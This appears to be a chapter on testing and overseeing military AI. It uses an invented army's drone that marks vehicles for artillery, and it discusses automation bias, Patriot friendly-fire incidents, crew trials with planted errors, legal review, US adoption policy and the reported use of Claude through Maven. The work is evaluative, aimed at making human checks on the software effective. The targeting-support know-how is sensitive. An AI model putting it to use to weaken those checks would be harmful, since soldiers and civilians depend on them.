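Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. An operator may overlook a tank because the software didn't draw a box around it, or report a tractor as a target because the software did. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

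Automation bias can make a team perform worse than the operator alone, even when the software is good. Suppose a rested operator finds 92 per cent of vehicles on raw video, and the software finds 90 per cent. If the operator stops searching and only checks the boxes the software draws, the team finds at most 90 per cent.

A display's design also affects how well people use accurate information. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate it themselves during combat. An engineer with combat experience had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s.

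### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

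The Patriot crew had followed their rules and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) adds that the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The British inquiry also found causes that had little to do with trust. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the system against, and an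 approver in that position can do little except agree. The drone's operator is better able to check the system, because the raw video is on the same screen.

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only meant to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. A rehearsal would probably have shown that crews could take the order in two ways.

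In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Nobody was hurt.

In the Pentagon's official review, the Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Real threats were a very small share of the traffic, and two of the eleven engagements brought down friendly aircraft. The board concluded that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

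More control alone would not have been enough. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. Operational testing had already found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. The invented army's test unit should therefore send its list of known failures, at no cost, to whoever trains the drone's operators.

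### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

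Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If so, a one-hour introduction to AI might make soldiers more inclined to follow the software.

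Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though, since some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, with two choices and no time limit. That is barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Trained reconnaissance soldiers would have more skill to rely on.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error, according to Defense One (2026). In this test, that meant trusting an algorithm's mistaken identification of a target, although Defense One describes it as trusting a mistaken chatbot. Kahn and colleagues suspect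 that military education helped but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the public had taken the test about two years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

Soldiers may also trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a real targeting system. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that claims about automation bias in targeting often lack evidence. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching, which is a fair worry about any trial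 of this kind. A soldier who distrusts a system in general can still approve a wrong target, so an approval rate doesn't measure how many errors soldiers catch.

Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful judgements. For the drone, an explanation might be a magnified picture beside each box. The army should check that the picture helps operators accept more correct boxes without accepting more wrong ones. LASR warns that an explanation written by an AI can hide the real reason for a result.

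### A trial with planted errors

The test unit can measure its own crews once it knows how often the software fails. It recruits twenty soldiers from the reconnaissance regiment who have finished the normal operator course. The company's staff do not take part, because they know how the software tends to behave and would probably do better than soldiers would.

For two days, the soldiers watch recorded flights on the screen they would use in the field, half the time with boxes and half without. Ten soldiers start with the boxes on and ten with them off, and the groups swap footage so that neither condition has easier vehicles to spot.

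With the boxes on, each soldier watches recordings of 40 vehicles, four of which have no box. The software missed some of these four during the winter trial. For the rest, the unit erases the boxes from half-hidden vehicles, because a tank in the open without a box is too easy to notice. The unit also adds boxes to a few tractors and sheds, and counts how many of them the soldiers report.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since soldiers who see the software fail every few minutes will watch it more closely than they would in service. The soldiers also shouldn't be able to guess when an error is coming. Ding cites a US audit which found that crews in Aegis tests could work out the likely direction, timing and type of the threats, partly from aircraft leaving the test area. In the drone trial, nobody in the room should know which recordings contain errors.

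In half the sessions, the soldiers are rested and watch one drone. In the other half, they have been on duty for five hours, watch two drones and answer a radio. Across the twenty soldiers, each condition includes 40 vehicles that the system misses, so a measured catch rate of 60 per cent could be off by about 15 points either way, which is still precise enough to reveal a large drop. Suppose the soldiers catch 24 of the 40 when rested and 8 when overloaded. The table scales these invented results up to 1,000 vehicles.

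| Per 1,000 vehicles | Fresh crews | Overloaded crews |
|---|---|---|
| Crews miss without the software | 80 | 300 |
| Software misses | 100 | 100 |
| Crews catch, of those 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Team misses | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |

The operator's check is much weaker when crews are overloaded, but the software is also more useful then. It halves the number of vehicles that fresh crews miss and cuts the number that overloaded crews miss by nearly three-quarters. An army that tested only fresh crews would underestimate both the software's benefit and the number of vehicles that crews and software together will miss in battle.

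The table's figures hold only if crews accept every correct box. If overloaded crews wrongly dismissed 5 per cent of the 900 correct boxes, they would lose 45 vehicles while catching only 20 that the software had missed. The team would then miss 12.5 per cent of the vehicles, more than the software would alone. The army would still need the operator to reject boxes drawn around tractors.

The unit should repeat the trial after the regiment has used the drone for several months. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to show how months of correct boxes affect a person's attention. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the software's misses from 10 to 6 per cent, but fresh crews have come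 to trust it and now catch only 20 per cent of those misses. The team would then miss 4.8 per cent of vehicles, up from 4 per cent before the update.

The repeat should include the sessions without boxes. Hawley warns that operators can lose basic skills when automation does the work. If fresh crews used to find 92 per cent of vehicles on raw video and now find 80 per cent, the army will be worse off whenever it has to switch the software off.

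### Whether human approval is enough

The case for relying on a human approver is fairly good when there is time. The approver may have information that the software lacks, such as that a friendly column is due on that road. The Israeli and West Point experiments also suggest that soldiers are less gullible than critics fear. LASR, which is sceptical of human approval as a general answer, accepts that it works well for slower, low-risk tasks. The reconnaissance drone mostly fits that description. It produces about fifteen boxes in six hours, so the operator has plenty of time to zoom in.

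The case weakens as the tempo rises. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a box, one person can check 180 an hour. A headquarters screen that combines feeds from many drones during an attack might show 300 an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. Operators will have to skip some boxes or check all of them badly. Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence does not by itself establish oversight. Still, it can affect how closely officials examine a system. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They blame the lack of scrutiny on a flawed presumption about human control.

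More human control can also do harm. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Hawley says the rule therefore effectively put the Patriot out of action, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. Hawley also thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot.

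An army can settle much of this argument for its own system by measuring the catch rate at several speeds, perhaps 30, 100 and 300 boxes an hour. If the rate falls sharply between 100 and 300, the operating envelope should limit each operator to about 100 boxes an hour. Above that limit, the army can add operators or require the software to meet the threshold on its own. For an interceptor that gives its crew only ten seconds, relying on the software alone may be the only realistic option.

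### What a small force can afford

This is some of the cheapest testing in the programme. Paying twenty soldiers for two days might cost €10,000, and preparing the recordings another €10,000, compared with €450,000 for the flying trial. The soldiers may have to learn to use the drone anyway, and looking for the software's mistakes is useful training.

An army that already holds exercises can add a second test at little cost, because the umpires know where the vehicles are and the exercise itself tires the crews. During one night of a week-long exercise, the unit can hide the boxes for a few vehicles and count how many the crews still report. The exercise commander has to know about the test, and nobody should plant errors while units are firing live ammunition. The results should not go on a soldier's record, or crews will start reporting things they doubt are vehicles to avoid being marked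 down for a miss.

The same method works for the planning agent at headquarters. The unit takes twenty of the agent's plans and puts a serious fault into five, such as a drone without enough battery to get home or a search of the wrong valley. Staff officers get ten minutes to approve or reject each plan, then repeat the test on fresh plans with two minutes for each. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so officers may find these faults harder to notice than a missing box. If they catch four of the five faulty plans with ten minutes for each but only one with two minutes, the headquarters should not count an officer's signature as a check on any plan it needs that fast.

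## Deciding whether to field a system and checking it in service

By spring, the invented army has results from the flying trial, the red team and its own operators, and the minister has to decide whether to order thirty drones. Over bare ground, the software missed 7 of 100 vehicles, within the limit of ten. Over snow, it missed 16. After allowing for tests that shared the same weather, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the software finds at least about 73 per cent of vehicles over snow, but the requirement is 80 per cent. False alerts stayed within the limit over both.

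### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The system met every threshold, and no remaining doubt would change how soldiers use it | Not yet, because of the snow results |
| Accept with limits | It works in some conditions, and the army can keep it to those | Boxes on over bare ground, off over snow |
| Fix and retest | Someone understands the fault and can correct it in time | Retrain on snow footage and fly again next winter |
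| Refuse | It fails where the army needs it most, or the old method does as well | The right answer if it had missed 40 vehicles on both kinds of ground |

The minister can combine these. A sensible order might be ten drones now for use over bare ground, and the other twenty only if they pass a second snow trial.

A limit is only useful if someone can enforce it. A commander who badly wants to know what is in the next valley will ignore an instruction to "use with caution in winter", but a setting that switches off the detection boxes on every drone in a snow-covered sector will probably work. The limited approval also needs an end date, or it may become permanent. Australia provisionally accepted its Seasprite helicopters, and its navy was left with aircraft that never met the contract.

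Refusing to field a drone after a trial is the hardest decision, because the programme has already paid for the trial and the regiment that would use the drone has planned around it. The minister could make refusing easier by writing down, before the first test flight, which results would end the purchase.

### Signatures, doubts and expiry dates

People should sign only for what they can judge. The head of the test unit certifies that the results are complete, and a military lawyer certifies that the army can use the drone lawfully within the stated limits. The regiment's commander certifies that the crews can keep to those limits. The minister signs the decision and accepts the remaining risk.

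Some risk always remains, so Kapusta and colleagues treat approval as valid only while the system stays within its scope, keeps working and poses risks that the army still accepts. They also want the team to write its monitoring plan before the main tests begin. This is good advice because the people who understand the system best tend to move to another project once it enters service.

The decision record for the drone could fit on one page. Its most important part would list what the army still doesn't know.

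| Remaining doubt | Limit while it remains | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| The software may miss more than a quarter of the opponent's vehicles | Nobody reports an area as clear because it has no boxes | When the opponent fields a new type |
| Performance over snow is unproven | Boxes off over snow | At the second winter trial |
| New decoys may fool the software | Artillery needs a second source before it fires | After a month, or at the first new decoy |
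| Tired crews catch few of the software's misses | One drone per operator | After six months of service |

Evidence about how a system handles decoys may be worthless within weeks, while a test of its battery in the cold should hold for years. As a backstop, the whole approval could lapse after twelve months unless someone renews it, so that the system is switched off if everyone forgets.

Any commander should be able to restrict the drone's use immediately and without permission, but widening its use should require the signature of the minister or someone the minister has named.

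### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a member state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can't field it if the law would prohibit every use, and has to impose restrictions if the law would prohibit only some uses.

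More than 170 states belong to the treaty, but fewer than 20 countries are publicly known to conduct such reviews, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The count dates from 2019, and states tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Even so, most members probably don't comply. The United States and Israel review weapons, although neither has joined the treaty.

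A buyer can't leave the review to the seller's government. The duty covers acquisition as well as development, and it concerns the rules that bind the buyer, which may have joined treaties that the seller's government has not. The review needn't be expensive, though. Buchan explains that the treaty doesn't require a standing committee and that one official can do the work with help from technical experts. The invented army could give the job to one lawyer who works closely with the test unit.

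The drone carries no weapon, but it probably still needs legal review because its boxes can lead to artillery fire. Lawyers usually define a "means" of warfare as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and several include surveillance systems that process information for targeting. Buchan applies this definition to Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which suggest people and buildings as targets, even though humans make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate falls outside the definition.

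The lawyer doesn't have to be an engineer, but must understand how the company trained the model, what the tests found and what effects the system is likely to have. For the drone, the overall detection rate matters less than what the software marks by mistake. Suppose it raised 22 false alerts over bare ground, 15 of them for tractors and timber lorries and one for a school bus. Those results could support using the software if an operator checks every object it marks, but rule out letting artillery fire without that check.

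Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, suggests asking whether an army can prove that a particular system, in a particular setting, performs its task in line with the law. His example is a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them, and he recommends testing on thousands of such ambiguous scenes. Callahan works for Scale AI, which supplies military AI, and is naturally optimistic about what testing can achieve. If the trucks look identical from the air, more test footage will not enable the system to tell them apart by camera. Testing can still show whether the software marks them anyway. If it does, the army needs another source of information before it attacks.

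Buchan warns that if nobody can explain how a system tells civilians from combatants, its good record may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too strong if the record comes from a well-designed trial, which can rule out luck to a stated level of confidence. The worry is justified when conditions change, because without an explanation the lawyer can't tell whether the record will hold. The lawyer can then impose limits, such as restricting the system to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout. If the limits are impractical or inadequate, the army can't lawfully field the system.

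States and scholars disagree about when an updated system needs a new review. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change, such as converting software that defends a network into software that attacks the enemy's. Making a drone lighter so that it uses less fuel wouldn't count. The lawyer and the test unit could agree in advance which changes require a new review. A retrained model with similar error rates might need only a note on file, while letting artillery fire on the basis of a box alone would need a full review even if the software stayed the same. Small states can draw on the three expert meetings Australia has convened on reviewing autonomous weapons, the latest of which is summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

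### The case for speed

These checks take time, and Ukraine's experience is the strongest case for shortening them. Short of tanks and artillery, Ukraine turned to cheap drones, at first mostly imported or converted from civilian models and later mostly made at home. In April 2023 it set up Brave1, a state body that connects soldiers with suppliers and helps to test new equipment in operations. Feedback from the front leads to rapid changes and regular software updates. Goussac and Boulanin note that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy finds countermeasures, so a system that spends a year in trials may be obsolete by the time it is fielded.

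Going without a system also has drawbacks, which a test report can easily omit. Based on the invented crew trial, a regiment that passes about 90 vehicles a month would find roughly 20 more of them with the software on if its crews are overloaded, and about four more if they are fresh. In a war, a two-month delay could therefore leave 7 to 40 enemy vehicles unreported. In peacetime, the crews would lose some training.

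But the army knows those figures only because it ran the trial. Without a trial, the minister would be comparing a known delay with a benefit that might not exist.

Ukraine's method also relies on the front line, which provides realistic conditions and a determined opponent every day. A peacetime army that skips its trials takes the same risk but gets very little of the feedback. It can come closer to Ukraine's method with frequent exercises and a supplier who responds within days.

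### The American course in 2026

US policy is to field new AI models quickly. In a strategy dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, directed its AI office to get the newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Suppliers' ability to do this is to be a main criterion in future purchases. The department lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

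The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing "operational risks". The board can't waive the statutes on operational testing, but those cover major weapons and leave out a lot of software. The Pentagon had already cut its independent testing office.

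President Trump signed a broader memorandum on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting adoption first. That is a fair summary of the emphasis, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also makes assurance one of four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it bars companies from being able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It gave officials 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review.

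Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue against this approach, although they think many of the old barriers deserved to go. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it, so rushed testing can defeat its own purpose. They add that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. They object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. They are right about the money, but the memorandum does assign the testing methods to the heads of defence and intelligence, with the National Security Agency's director acting for the Pentagon.

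### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

By then the military had already used a frontier model in a major war. In the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February, the US command for the region used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets, Kane and Chaudhry report. President Trump had told agencies and contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, according to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026). Such an order takes time to carry out, but the episode suggests that a model is hard to remove once staff depend on it.

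The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said forces used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. These figures are good evidence that staff found Maven useful, or at least fast, but they don't show how many of its suggestions were wrong, how many people checked them, or how long each check took. Stanley said his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but the article gives no error rates.

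*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on the first day of the war hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The school adjoined a Revolutionary Guard base, and Breaking Defense cites reports that out-of-date intelligence led to the strike. Neither account establishes that AI selected the school, and people made errors of this kind long before AI. Still, a model that passes every test could rapidly repeat an old mistake in a database. An army that uses AI in targeting should check the age of its data as carefully as it checks the model, and show when each suggested target was last confirmed.

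### What a small military can copy

A small army does not need the 30-day deadline, but it could often meet it without skipping tests. Replaying stored footage takes an afternoon, and regrading the planning agent's tasks takes two officers a little over a week. Only the flying trial has to wait for snow. The deadline becomes dangerous if officials field the new version regardless of the test results.

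A small buyer could also copy the American demands for feedback "within days not years" and for systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help. Both would cost it relatively little if it asked for them before signing the contract.

A board that can waive rules is also worth having, because some rules are pointless for a drone that costs less than a lorry. The June memorandum sets useful terms for a different kind of waiver, which lets agencies keep working with suppliers that have repeatedly broken its policies. Those waivers last no more than a year, and the agency's head must report them in writing within 30 days. The invented army could apply the same terms to any waiver that lets it skip a test. The head of the test unit should sit on the board, and the skipped test should go on the list of remaining doubts.

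The American approach also depends on resources a small army doesn't have. The Pentagon can choose among eight suppliers, gather data from three million staff and absorb an expensive failure. An army with one supplier and thirty drones may not regain its soldiers' trust after a single failure.

### Checking the drone in service

Britain's directive requires teams to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate". CSIS recommends comparing a system's results in service with those from before the purchase, and evaluating it again if they decline.

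1. **Field in stages.** Four drones fly first, while a second soldier watches the raw video and headquarters relies on that soldier's reports. After 59 missions without a serious failure, enough to show a rate below 5 per cent, the army can field the rest of the first ten. At three missions a day, this takes about three weeks.
2. **Keep logs.** Someone checks every week that the drones' logs are complete and that all the drones run the approved version.
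3. **Check a random sample.** A trained soldier watches a tenth of the recordings without boxes and marks every vehicle. If the regiment passes three vehicles a day, that sample will contain only about nine a month, so the unit also flies over its own hidden tanks.
4. **Report incidents.** Crews report a serious failure or near miss within a day, in a few lines and without blame. The unit saves the recording before anyone updates the drone.
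5. **Retest when something changes.** The decision record lists the triggers, so nobody has to argue about them during a war.
6. **Practise the way back.** Once a month, crews fly with the boxes off. Once a year, the army tries to return every drone to the previous software version within a day.

| Trigger | What the army does at once | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Keeps the old version on most drones | Stored footage, then 20 flights |
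| New theatre | Brings back the second soldier | Local footage and flights over known vehicles |
| New enemy tactic | Warns crews and sends them a photograph | Two days with the red team |
| Too many failures | Restricts use | Depends on the cause |
| Twelve months without any of these | Nothing until the approval lapses | Stored footage and the crew trial |

The number of boxes the software draws per hour is a warning sign that is even easier to monitor, because nobody has to know where the real vehicles are. If it has averaged 2.4 for months and falls to 0.8, someone should find out whether the opponent has left or a new camera setting is making the software miss vehicles.

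### Twelve failures in a hundred missions

Suppose the minister accepted that the software would spoil 5 per cent of missions, for example by crashing or by sending a false report that headquarters acts on. In the next 100 missions, it spoils 12. This could be bad luck. If the true rate is still 5 per cent and the missions are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures is:

C(100, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(100 − *k*)

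Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* missions fail. Adding up the results for 12 to 100 failures gives about 0.4 per cent, or one chance in 230.

| Failures in 100 missions | Chance of at least this many if the rate is still 5% | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | Carry on |
| 10 | 3% | Look for a cause |
| 12 | 0.4% | Restrict use and look for a cause |

If a fault that raises the failure rate to 12 per cent appears in only one month out of fifty, about three in ten alarms at this level will be false, so an alarm doesn't make it 99.6 per cent certain that the software has got worse. But restricting the drone causes little disruption. The second soldier returns, headquarters asks for another source before acting, and the flights continue.

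Waiting for 12 failures, however, could delay the response to a real problem. If the true failure rate had doubled to 10 per cent, the army would see 12 or more failures in only about 30 per cent of months, and ten or more in 55 per cent. Restricting use at ten would catch more faults, but with monthly checks the army would have a 29 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Looking for a cause at ten and restricting use at 12 is a reasonable compromise. The army should also restrict use after any failure that kills someone, whatever the count.

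To find the cause, the unit sorts the failures by software version, place, weather and crew. If nine of the 12 happened in one valley during one week, they were not independent, and the arithmetic overstates the evidence against the software as a whole. The unit would also know to look for a cause in that valley, where the opponent may have moved a jammer. The army could then lift the restriction everywhere else.

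The unit should lift the restriction only after it has found the cause and confirmed the repair, or has run enough further missions with the second soldier to show that the rate is acceptable. One better month isn't enough, because the month after an unusually bad one tends to be better even if nobody has fixed anything.

### Failures that nobody sees

The count of 12 includes only failures that somebody noticed. In a trial, the testers know where every tank is. In combat, a missed tank usually leaves no trace in the records, because the operator sees what looks like an empty forest and reports no tank. If the tank later fires on a patrol, the survivors are unlikely to connect it with a drone that flew over two days earlier. Other evidence is lost too. A drone's recordings may be lost when the enemy shoots it down, artillery often destroys the evidence of what it hit, and crews under fire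 are unlikely to fill in forms.

The army can estimate how many vehicles the system missed by comparing two sources. Suppose the soldier who reviews recordings finds 30 vehicles without boxes in an area, and patrols that later search the same area find 20, including 12 that the reviewer also found. The reviewer therefore found 60 per cent of the patrols' vehicles. If the reviewer also found 60 per cent of all the missed vehicles, there were about 50, though the two lists together contain only 38. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true figure is probably higher, because both sources tend to find the vehicles that are easiest to see.

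A fall in incident reports may mean that the software has improved, that crews have stopped reporting because no one acted on their earlier reports, or that they have stopped using the software. The log should therefore record when operators switch off the boxes, and the unit should visit any crew that does so often, because that crew may have noticed a fault that no one has reported.
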